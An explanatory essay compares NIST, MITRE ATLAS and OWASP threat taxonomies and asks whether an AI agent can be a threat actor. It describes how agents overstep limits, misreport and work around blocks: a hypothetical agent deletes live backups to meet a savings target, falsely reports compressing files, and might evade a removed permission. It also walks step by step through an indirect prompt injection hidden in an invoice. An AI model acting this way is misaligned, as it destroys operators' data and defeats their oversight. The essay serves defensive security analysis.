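# Security threat taxonomies and the AI system as a threat actor

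## What is a threat actor, and what roles can an AI system play in an attack?

A security threat taxonomy is an organised catalogue of the ways a computer system can be harmed. Security teams have long used these catalogues to plan against people such as criminals, spies and resentful employees. More recently, several organisations have published catalogues for AI systems. The best known are ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE; the lists from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security; and MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

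These catalogues differ in the role AI plays in the harm they describe. An attacker may target an AI system or use one as a tool. An AI system may also cause harm that no outsider asked for. In announcing its top ten risks for "agentic" applications (software in which a model takes actions as well as producing text), OWASP (2025) said that early adopters had already encountered misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

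### How a threat model uses a taxonomy

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, who or what could cause that, and what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions. A team first asks what it is working on, and draws the system with its data, accounts and connections. It then asks what can go wrong, what to do about each problem, and whether it did the job well enough.

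A taxonomy is most useful when the team asks what can go wrong, because few people can answer that from scratch. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists seventeen numbered threats, each with suggested mitigations, and provides a series of questions that lead the team to the relevant threats. One question is whether the AI relies on stored memory for its decisions. If it does, the team should consider memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data in that memory. The suggested mitigations include checking what goes into memory and keeping sessions apart.

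The drawback is that a cause of harm missing from the catalogue gets no control unless somebody happens to think of it. A team can also narrow the analysis by reading the question "what can go wrong?" as "what could an attacker do?" OWASP describes threat modelling as analysis from an adversarial perspective, but none of the four questions it takes from the Manifesto mentions an adversary. The Manifesto also warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries.

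### Threat sources and threat actors

An asset is anything the organisation has reason to protect. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes applications, equipment, physical plant and personnel among assets. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. This definition covers weak procedures and poor management as well as faulty code.

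A threat source is whatever can cause the harm. NIST gives the example of a server going offline. The cause could be a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. These causes mostly require different defences, even though the resulting event is the same.

NIST sorts threat sources into four types. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers. They include privileged insiders, competitors and suppliers. Accidental sources are people who make errors in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment, cooling and power systems, or software that fails because of age, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected range. Environmental sources are fires, floods and outages of external infrastructure that the organisation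 cannot control.

The type determines what the assessor asks next. For an adversary, the assessor rates capability, intent and targeting, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Capability means expertise and resources. Targeting ranges from having no particular victim to persistently pursuing specific people or functions after reconnaissance. The intent scale is odd because it combines how much damage the adversary wants to do with how much it minds being discovered. At the bottom, an adversary wants to deface or disrupt something and does not care who notices. One step below the top, it wants to undermine critical parts of a core function and takes great care to stay hidden. At the top, it minds exposure only if that would interfere with its goals.

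The other three types get one rating, for the range of their effects. The assessor infers the likelihood of an adversarial threat from the three ratings, and the likelihood of any other threat from past records and other data. So if a threat source is classed as a failure, the assessor is never asked to consider what it was trying to do. NIST wrote the scheme in 2012 as an example for organisations to adapt, and its age may explain why it has no category for software that plans.

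Definitions of "threat actor" vary. NIST's glossary collects several from its own publications, including "an individual or a group posing a threat" and "the source of risk that can result in harmful impact". The second is broad enough to include natural hazards such as floods. STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence, is stricter. Its schema, as reproduced in lmodel, a public collection of data models, restricts the term to actual individuals, groups or organisations believed to have malicious intent. An AI system could therefore count as a threat actor under NIST's broader definition but not under the STIX one.

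A more useful definition, between these, is that a threat actor is a threat source that chooses its actions to achieve an aim. This includes a burglar but not a flood. The definition leaves open whether the actor must be human, and it does not require malice. Whether a model can have intent in a fuller sense is a separate dispute.

Adversaries also respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Threat shifting is a good way to tell an actor from a fault such as a power cut, which does not adapt to safeguards.

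### Agents, injection, deputies and misalignment

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. OWASP adds memory to the usual components and notes that agents often work through machine accounts and access keys, which may lack the oversight that a human login gets. An AI agent, then, is a system in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools, credentials and often lasting memory.

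Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The text may be in a web page, an email or a tool's output. It works because agents do not separate data from instructions. For example, an agent receives a document and the instruction to summarise it as the same kind of input.

An earlier version of this problem is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it stored usage statistics and where the company kept its billing file. One user supplied the billing file's name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler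 had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permissions, with no way to specify which to use for each file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An AI agent with broad database access is in much the same position when a user without that access persuades it to run a query. The agent may be easier to misuse, because it has no equivalent of the dedicated field in which Hardy's compiler received the file name.

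Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers or operators did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines it more narrowly, as cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here is broad enough to include a bias that training has left in the model as a kind of instinct, and neither definition requires the model to deceive anyone.

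Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from misuse, where the user is the adversary, and from mistakes, where there is no adversary and the system did not know that its output would do harm. Their fourth group, structural risks, covers harm from the interaction of many parties and is unrelated to NIST's structural failures. They separate the groups this way because a bad human and a bad AI call for different defences, and they accept that the groups overlap.

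### One deletion, four causes

An AI system can have three roles in a harmful event. It is a target when someone attacks it, a tool when an attacker uses it, and an actor when the harmful course of action originates with the AI.

Take a company that keeps backups of its customer records in cloud storage. An AI agent manages the storage and files incoming documents, and its credentials allow it to move, compress and delete files. One morning the backups are gone. Here are four ways it could have happened:

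- (a) An outsider sends the company an invoice containing hidden text, which tells any AI that reads it to clear the backup store. The agent reads the invoice and deletes the backups.
- (b) An outsider sets a separate AI system to work on the company's network. That system finds a reused password, gets in and deletes the backups. The company's own agent has no part in it.
- (c) The company tells the agent to cut storage costs by a third. Backups are the largest item on the bill. The agent deletes them and reports that it has compressed some old files. No attacker is involved.
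- (d) The agent has a standing order to delete backups more than ninety days old. It reads 05/11 as 11 May when the date meant 5 November, and in early December it deletes last month's backups.

The outsider's separate AI in (b) is the simplest to classify. It is a tool that raises the outsider's capability on NIST's scales, but the intent and targeting are still the outsider's.

The injected invoice in (a) is a borderline case, because the agent is the target of an attack while it reads and the outsider's unwitting instrument by the time it deletes anything. It is then a confused deputy, using the company's authority to do what the outsider wants. This sequence is hard to place in a catalogue, and OWASP, which calls it agent hijacking, lists it under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. Neither category makes the agent a threat actor, because the outsider chose the deletion.

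The cost-cutting agent in (c) does not fit naturally into NIST's 2012 scheme. (OWASP has a similar scenario, which Aikido, a security vendor, lists as cost optimisers deleting backups.) The adversarial type includes only people, their organisations and states, and the accidental type only people. That leaves structural failure, which also covers worn-out disks. An assessor who classifies the agent this way will rate only how far the damage spreads, even though the intent scale exists to capture behaviour like the false report. The misread date in (d) fits much more easily under structural failure.

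Both agents deleted the backups without an attacker, but they differ in whether they would look for another route if something blocked them. Suppose an administrator had withdrawn their permission to delete. The agent with the wrong date would get an error message and most likely report it. The cost-cutting agent would still have to cut the bill by a third. It might shorten the retention period so that the storage service deletes the backups automatically, or pass the job to another agent that still has permission. NIST's term for this is threat shifting, here by a change of method or resources.

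A diligent agent that has misread a date may also try a second route after being blocked, since as far as it can tell the files are overdue for deletion. The test works better if the block comes with a message telling the agent that these backups are current. The agent that misread the date then has no reason to continue, while the cost-cutting agent has learned nothing new, because it already knew the backups were current.

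The blocked-route test also does not fully match the definition that Shah and colleagues use, which depends on what the system knows. An agent that knowingly deleted live backups but gave up at the first refusal would be misaligned under their definition, but only a weak threat actor. The blocked-route test is more practical because a security team can run it by copying the agent into an isolated environment, removing a permission and watching what it does, while establishing what a model knew is much harder.

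### Two questions for any framework

A capable agent that has accepted the hidden instruction in the injected invoice may work around a refusal as persistently as the cost-cutting agent would. Persistence is evidence that an agent is pursuing an aim, but it doesn't show whose aim it is. So the first question about any catalogue entry is who set the harmful aim.

In (c), "harmful aim" means deleting the backups, not saving money. The company's instruction may have been careless, but the agent decided on the deletion by itself.

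The other question is whether an entry applies only when there is an attacker. This is more about the catalogue's wording than the facts of an incident. A title like "rogue agent" seems to cover the cost-cutting case, but if the entry's text describes only agents that an attacker has taken over, a team that relies on it will not plan for that case.

| Version | Who set the harmful aim? | Attacker present? | Role of the AI |
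|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Injected invoice | The outsider | Yes | Target, then tool |
| (b) Outsider's separate AI | The outsider | Yes | Tool |
| (c) Cost-cutting agent | The agent | No | Actor |
| (d) Misread date | Nobody | No | Source of an accident |

NIST's 2026 request divides the new risks of agents into adversarial attacks on models, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. Only the first two require an attacker, who also sets the aim. In announcing the request, NIST said uncompromised models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The cost-cutting agent plainly belongs in this third group. The misread date also fits the wording, though NIST's examples are misaligned objectives and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The outsider's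 separate AI is out of scope because NIST did not want comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that AI agents pose new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

The two questions can also have conflicting answers. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An attacker is present, but the aim came from the AI. A team working from an entry about malicious humans would notice the accomplice but could easily miss that the plan came from the AI. For mixed cases like this one, Shah and colleagues suggest starting with the defences against both misuse and misalignment.

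## Does MITRE ATLAS have a place for an AI that acts on its own?

The July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains no technique for an AI that does harm without an attacker, although several of its defences would work against such an AI. The technique is missing because the data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), describes threats as things that an adversary does to an AI system or with one.

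### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It is organized mainly by tactics, which are an adversary's goals at different stages of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Techniques are the methods of reaching those goals, and some have narrower sub-techniques. For example, LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection has three. The attacker can type malicious text directly into the model, leave it on a website or in a database for the model to read, or plant text that stays inactive until an event in the victim's systems triggers it.

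The July 2026 ATLAS file has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. It also has case studies, which are short accounts of particular attacks. Each one gives an actor and a target, and counts as either an incident or an exercise. Exercises are mostly demonstrations by researchers.

Techniques have also had a maturity rating since September 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it reflects the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest level, Feasible, requires only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher levels are Demonstrated and Realized.

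MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of them taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The July 2026 file also has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. Many of the techniques are ATT&CK techniques with an AI example attached.

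ATLAS and ATT&CK aren't always updated at the same time. ATLAS has included Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with systems the attacker has already compromised, only since April 2024. It added Lateral Movement, the tactic for spreading from one system to others, in October 2025, so older summaries of ATLAS may leave it out. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split, but ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July.

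### Who the adversary is

The descriptions of all 16 ATLAS tactics open with "The adversary is". In Privilege Escalation, the adversary is trying to gain higher-level permissions. In Impact, it is trying to manipulate, interrupt or destroy the victim's AI systems and data. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE calls agents "a valuable target" because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

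The words "rogue" and "misalign" do not appear in ATLAS's tactics, techniques or mitigations, and "autonomous" and "autonomously" appear once each. "AI agent" appears in more than thirty techniques and sub-techniques, as something that attackers study, poison, take over or launch.

The word "autonomous" appears in Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), a technique in which an attacker launches an agent inside the victim's systems. The attacker writes the agent's instructions, gives it tools and may switch off user confirmations so that they don't block it. The agent can then work out for itself how to reach the attacker's goals, which MITRE describes as "a loss of control for the adversary". This is the only technique that treats an AI's independence as a problem in itself, but only as a problem for the attacker. A company takes the same risk when it gives its own agent broad permissions and switches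 off the confirmations, but no technique covers that case.

The word "autonomously" appears in the ATLAS entry Local AI Agent (T0112.000), which covers agents that operate a user's computer or browser. In that entry, autonomy makes the agent worth attacking, because whoever controls the agent's behaviour gets the same access as the agent.

ATLAS does cover one fault that starts in the model. Language models sometimes invent software package names, and different models may invent the same ones. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062), an attacker collects these names, and in Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060), the attacker publishes a package under one of them and waits for someone to install it. The model makes the mistake on its own, but ATLAS covers it only where an attacker can exploit it.

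Societal Harm (T0048.002) comes closest to being a technique without an adversary. Its description mentions only harmful outcomes for the public or for vulnerable groups, such as children's exposure to vulgar content. However, it is a sub-technique of External Harms (T0048), in which adversaries abuse their access to a victim's system.

The mitigations are different. Several would make just as much sense if attackers didn't exist:

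- Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022) means training a model towards human values and goals. For agents, MITRE includes keeping actions within "scope of the designated task".
- Three entries on permissions (M0026 to M0028) recommend giving agents and their tools only the access that the task requires. An agent that acts for a user should never have permissions that the user couldn't get.
- Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) requires a person to approve an agent's actions beforehand, with more approvers where the consequences are serious.
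- Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (M0036) puts ceilings on an agent's retries, tool calls, delegation and spending.

So ATLAS lists mitigations for misalignment but does not list misalignment as a threat. A team that looks up defences threat by threat will find these controls only if an attack happens to call for the same ones. Otherwise, it would have to read through all the mitigations to find them.

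MITRE ATLAS case studies have a field for the actor, and none of the first thirty (CS0000 to CS0029) lists an AI there. The actor is a person or group in 27 of them and "Unknown" in three. One case study covers Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users bombarded Tay with abusive language until it produced similar abuse towards other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. MITRE lists "4chan Users" as the actor and Tay as the target, although the abuse that others received came from Tay. That seems right in this case, because the users set out to corrupt Tay.

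### Fourteen agent techniques and what followed

Nearly all the material on agents in ATLAS is recent. Of the 27 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE assigns only to agentic AI, 26 date from 30 September 2025 or later.

The first large batch, seven techniques and seven sub-techniques, came from work with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents and has its own open-source catalogue of attacks on them. In some, an attacker who is already inside the system finds out what data an agent can reach, which tools it has, and which events trigger it. Others involve stealing passwords from an agent's configuration file, or asking the agent for documents that an ordinary user couldn't open.

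AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) is the most distinctive of the fourteen additions. The attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory or in a chat thread, so the change in its behaviour lasts beyond one request. If the agent works in a shared Slack channel, one person's malicious message can affect how it later deals with everyone else there. Zenity presents the additions as a structured view of "how agents can be subverted", which is accurate, since all fourteen involve someone who subverts the agent or exploits its access.

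Later additions followed the same pattern:

| Date of entry | Technique | Role of the victim's agent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | Target |
| September 2025 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Tool |
| November 2025 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) | Tool |
| January 2026 | Deploy AI Agent (T0103) | None: the attacker brings the agent, as a tool |
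| January 2026 | AI Agent (T0108), for relaying an attacker's commands | Tool |
| March 2026 | Local AI Agent (T0112.000) | Target, then tool |
| March 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) | Usually target, then tool |

In some tool poisoning attacks, the AI plays very little part. In one variant (T0110.001), an email tool sends the message the agent requested and silently copies it to the attacker. The malicious part is ordinary code inside the tool, so the model never reads a malicious instruction or decides whether to follow one.

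*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes a February 2026 investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. The team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of the attacks and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. Sundar calls OpenClaw unique because it can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar's concern is that this independence opens new paths for exploitation, though it would also let an agent do harm that nobody asked for. By July, ATLAS listed OpenClaw's registry of add-on tools among the places where attackers publish poisoned tools (T0115.002).

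Escape to Host (T0105), which dates from ten days before Sundar's announcement, is an ATT&CK technique in which an adversary gets out of a container, a walled-off environment for running software, and reaches the machine underneath. In MITRE's AI example, the adversary is an attacker rather than the AI agent itself. The attacker edits the agent's configuration to turn off safety features or user confirmations, which could let the agent's tools run on the host machine instead of in the sandbox.

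Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases by May 2026. They write that a project with sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. They also write that agents which act with less human oversight create opportunities for adversaries and "new risks to an organization's threat landscape". The quoted phrase is broad enough to include an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. The techniques dated June and July 2026 cover stolen login cookies, poisoned datasets and tools, tampered prompt templates, and malware that receives commands through a chatbot's web page, but they don't cover an agent that goes wrong on its own.

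### One technique, step by step

Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) has the top maturity rating, Realized. It covers an adversary who uses an agent's tools to destroy files or data. That is the end of an attack, and ATLAS has entries for the earlier stages too. Version (a) of the backup example, in which an invoice with hidden text leads an agent to delete a company's backups, could go like this:

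1. The outsider emails the company's service addresses and studies the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. This is Active Scanning (T0006), and the agent is a target.
2. The outsider writes an instruction to clear the backup store and hides it in an invoice, perhaps as text in the same colour as the background. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) covers the hiding. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093), which mentions invoices specifically, covers the delivery.
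3. The agent reads the invoice and follows the hidden text. This is indirect prompt injection (T0051.001), and the attack on the agent has now succeeded.
4. The agent calls its storage tool with the company's credentials. This is AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053), and from here on the agent is the outsider's tool.
5. The storage tool deletes the backups, which is T0101.

The outsider might also tell the agent not to report what it has done, a trick that MITRE mentions under T0108.

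This coverage is good because a defender can try to break the sequence at any step, for instance by filtering what the agent reads or requiring a person's approval after it takes in untrusted text.

In version (c), where an agent deletes the backups to meet a savings target, only the last two steps happen. The tool call, the credentials and the loss are the same, and the storage log might look identical. But T0053 covers adversaries who use their access to an agent, and T0101 covers adversaries who invoke its tools. Neither description applies because there is no adversary, even though the title of T0101 fits.

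The difference matters in an investigation because someone who uses ATLAS to work backwards from the deletion will look for injected text that isn't there, and may then conclude that the attacker covered their tracks well. It would also be wrong, though tempting, to list the actor as "Unknown" in a case study, because the agent that deleted the files is known.

### AI as a tool in ATT&CK

ATT&CK covers AI mainly as a tool that attackers use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The term "AI-assisted" implies that the attacker is whoever used the AI.

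The structure of ATT&CK also lacks an obvious place for an AI that acts on its own. Alongside its techniques, version 20 lists 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. Groups are the attackers, and software is what they use. A model that helps an intruder would most naturally be listed as software. To include an agent that started an intrusion without a human behind it, MITRE would have to broaden its definition of a group or create a new kind of entry.

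ATLAS covers many uses of AI as a tool for attackers, as well as attacks on AI systems. Under Generate Malicious Commands (T0102), MITRE cites APT28, a hacking group with its own ATT&CK entry, whose LAMEHUG malware used a language model on the public hosting site Hugging Face. Other ATLAS entries cover deepfakes and chatbots that trick people into revealing passwords. Together, ATLAS and ATT&CK cover AI as a target and as a tool quite thoroughly.

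### The case for requiring an adversary

There are decent reasons to build a catalogue from observed attacks. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and much of its value comes from that. Attackers reuse methods that work, so a record of past attacks helps defenders guess what they will do next. It also lets a team rehearse by emulating an attacker, which requires a written account of the attacker's methods. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on emulating threats to AI systems in this way, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

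Tactics also presuppose an actor with a goal. Reconnaissance comes before Initial Access because an intruder wants to get in. When an AI system misreads a date and deletes something as a result, no further stage follows, so a catalogue of attack stages is of little help in describing the error. If ATLAS included every AI system failure, it would fill up with ordinary software faults that other methods already handle.

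The argument from observation is weaker for ATLAS than for ATT&CK, because ATLAS accepts techniques that have only worked in research. Of the 27 entries for agents alone, eight have the rating Realized, sixteen Demonstrated and three only Feasible. Of the first thirty case studies, 23 are exercises and seven are incidents. If a laboratory demonstration is enough to include an attack on an agent, a laboratory demonstration of an agent misbehaving without an attacker would be equally good evidence. The catalogue's scope therefore keeps version (c) out more than any standard of evidence does.

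MITRE is entitled to set that scope, and "Adversarial" is the first word of the full name. But teams that treat ATLAS as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent can miss failures that no adversary causes. For example, the July 2026 mitigation AI Red Team (M0035) advises organisations to simulate "realistic adversary behavior", use ATLAS to choose which behaviours to try, and define the adversary's objectives, access and resources. A team that follows this advice will send its backup agent hostile invoices. It has no particular reason to give the agent a tight savings target, leave it alone for a weekend and check what it deletes, although that test would be easy to run.

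A team can close part of the gap by reading "the adversary" as the agent itself. MITRE doesn't define the word in the tactic descriptions, and several techniques fit this reading well. An agent could change its own configuration to remove a requirement for human approval (T0081), collect passwords through its tools (T0098), edit a chat history to hide what it did (T0092) or leave its sandbox (T0105). The Reconnaissance and Initial Access tactics mostly don't apply, because the company has already given the agent access.

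But this reading helps only with an agent that behaves like an intruder. The cost-cutting agent in version (c) used a permission the company had given it, on files it was supposed to manage. It didn't steal a password, raise its privileges or escape from anything. At most, its false report about compressing old files resembles covering its tracks, and by then the backups were gone. The ATLAS entries that could have saved the backups are the mitigations on permissions and human approval, but the team would have needed some other reason to adopt them.

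## What does OWASP's language-model list mean by excessive agency?

The Excessive Agency entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers the damage that can follow when a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The entry applies whatever made the model misbehave, so it covers the injected invoice, the misread date and the cost-cutting agent. It therefore gives a team a reason to limit an agent's permissions even when there is no apparent attacker. It doesn't classify the AI as a threat actor, because OWASP attributes the fault to the system that people built around the model.

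### What an OWASP Top 10 is

An OWASP Top 10 is a ranked list of risks meant to raise awareness among people who build and secure software. The best-known list covers web applications. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing for AI agents, notes that the lists have no legal force but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

The entries in the LLM list are mostly weaknesses, not types of attacker, and come with examples and ways to prevent them. Some, such as Data and Model Poisoning, mainly concern attacks, but others, such as Misinformation, can occur without an attacker.

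OWASP has published three editions of the list, for 2023, 2025 and 2026. OWASP (2026) dates the latest to 3 August 2026, and according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list grew from 46 pages to 122. Entry numbers change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 but now means Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway computing use and cost. A test report that cites "LLM06" without a year is therefore ambiguous.

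### The definition and its three root causes

In the 2026 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports it, Excessive Agency is a vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, has the same definition and the same three root causes:

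- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the task requires. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and chooses a third-party tool that can also edit and delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that the account behind a tool has too much access. A tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without anyone's approval, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

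Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy can all contribute to one incident. In OWASP's main example, a personal assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but its mail tool can also send messages. An attacker sends an email that instructs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, with a login that only allows reading, or by making the user review and send every message. Limiting how many messages the tool can send would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

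The advice changed little in 2026 because, according to Citadelo, the root problems are much the same. Respan describes an emphasis on controls outside the model, with ordinary trusted code holding the credentials and a policy engine with fixed rules checking each privileged call as it runs. The 2025 edition already told developers to let downstream systems decide what to allow "rather than relying on an LLM".

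### Why the cause doesn't matter

The 2025 definition applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and Respan's account of the 2026 entry has nearly the same clause. OWASP's 2025 list of common triggers includes hallucination, which may come from a harmless but badly written prompt or a poor model, and prompt injection, which may come from a malicious user, a compromised tool or another agent that has been compromised. The recommended limits are the same for both, although only injection requires an attacker.

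The missing backups show why this is useful. If the company had set its storage service to block deletion of any backup less than ninety days old, the rule would have protected the recent backups from the agent that read the invoice, the agent that misread the date and the agent that was cutting costs. The company would not have had to predict which of these would happen. It could also add the rule after the loss without first working out the cause.

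The company gave the outsider's separate AI no agency, so that system's break-in with a reused password is an ordinary intrusion rather than a case of excessive agency.

### What the entry leaves out

The cost-cutting agent fits the definition less well than the other two. It didn't hallucinate, and nobody injected a prompt. OWASP's list of triggers isn't exhaustive, and "regardless" is broad enough to cover the case, but "malfunction" is an odd word for an agent that found an effective way to cut the bill. In announcing the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that security must assume AI will "sometimes fail or be fooled". A developer who considers only those two possibilities probably won't plan for an agent that understands the situation and goes ahead anyway.

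The word "excessive" also poses a difficulty, because OWASP measures excess against the task. An agent with a standing order to delete old backups needs a delete function and permission to use it. A storage rule can limit that permission by the age of the backup, but if the job requires more discretion than a fixed rule allows, the main remaining safeguard is human approval. This works only if the approver sees what the agent is about to do. The cost-cutting agent reported that it had compressed some old files, and someone who read only that description might well have approved the action. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool or the downstream system, which helps because the request can then show the actual command.

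The bigger omission is an agent that works around its limits, as the cost-cutting agent might by shortening the retention period. Afterwards, the team could use OWASP's scheme to classify its access to that setting as one more excessive permission. To prevent the workaround, though, they would have had to realise beforehand that permission to change the retention period was, in effect, permission to delete. They would also have had to catch every other permission of this kind, because an agent looking for another route may need only one.

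Some of the 2025 advice does make workarounds harder. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the machine, because they allow so many undesirable actions. However, the list mentions other agents only as a source of malicious input, not as a means for a blocked agent to get around a restriction. The listed measures also don't change the model itself. After the loss, a team that follows them will trim permissions and add approvals, but nothing specifically directs it to check whether the same model would treat its next savings target the same way.

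Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, argues that restricting an AI system makes it less secure, because it needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes him as saying that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He adds that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on each run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance.

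The point about approval is a fair criticism of relying on reviews before deployment, but a storage service can refuse a deletion request that nobody predicted. The argument about self-repair is harder to answer. OWASP objects only to agency beyond what the task needs, so it allows a repair agent the permissions it needs for repairs. But if the task is "keep our systems secure", it is hard to name a permission the agent could never need. The entry therefore gives the least guidance on agents with the broadest jobs, and those agents could also do the most damage.

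### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based earlier rankings on a vote among practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 reported incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to process the records and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The project leads gave the vote three quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the incidents one quarter, so that a single noisy year of data couldn't override the practitioners' judgement.

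| Entry | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes and incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Agreed |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Agreed |
| Misinformation (Overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top by incidents |

Practitioners ranked prompt injection as the top risk, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible but difficult to test, since the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the risk. The way incidents are sorted may also lower the count. In the mailbox example, an injection starts the attack, excessive agency lets it succeed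 and sensitive information leaks out. If a classifier files such a case under its outcome, it is not counted as prompt injection.

Misinformation, which means false or misleading output that people or other software rely on, had the widest gap between votes and incidents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from a software security vendor, concludes that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, while "the most expensive failures" involve no attacker. The point about practitioners seems right, but the claim about expense goes further than the evidence, because OWASP ranked the categories by number of incidents, which doesn't show what each one cost.

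Votes and incidents both supported ranking Excessive Agency higher. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, says the two agree "most clearly" on this entry. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Citadelo reports that OWASP has the most confidence in its ranking of Sensitive Information Disclosure. Still, nobody seems to dispute that the incidents support the rise. Only Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth.

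However, the rise is weak evidence about AI systems as actors. Since the category doesn't distinguish between causes, its total can combine agents that attackers hijacked with agents that failed by themselves. The data may also overrepresent attacks, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products, and a company whose own agent deleted its backups would have little reason to report the incident to them.

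### Is the model "an actor in its own right"?

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web security testing, reports that the Excessive Agency entry now refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications when the model is "an actor in its own right". This does not necessarily mean that OWASP now recognises the AI as a possible threat actor.

Such a reference probably exists, since OWASP says the 2026 edition maps its risks to the agentic list. But Respan, Mend.io and, later in its article, Invicti all use the distinction between component and actor to mark the boundary of the whole LLM list. All three say the list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The model becomes an actor once it has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

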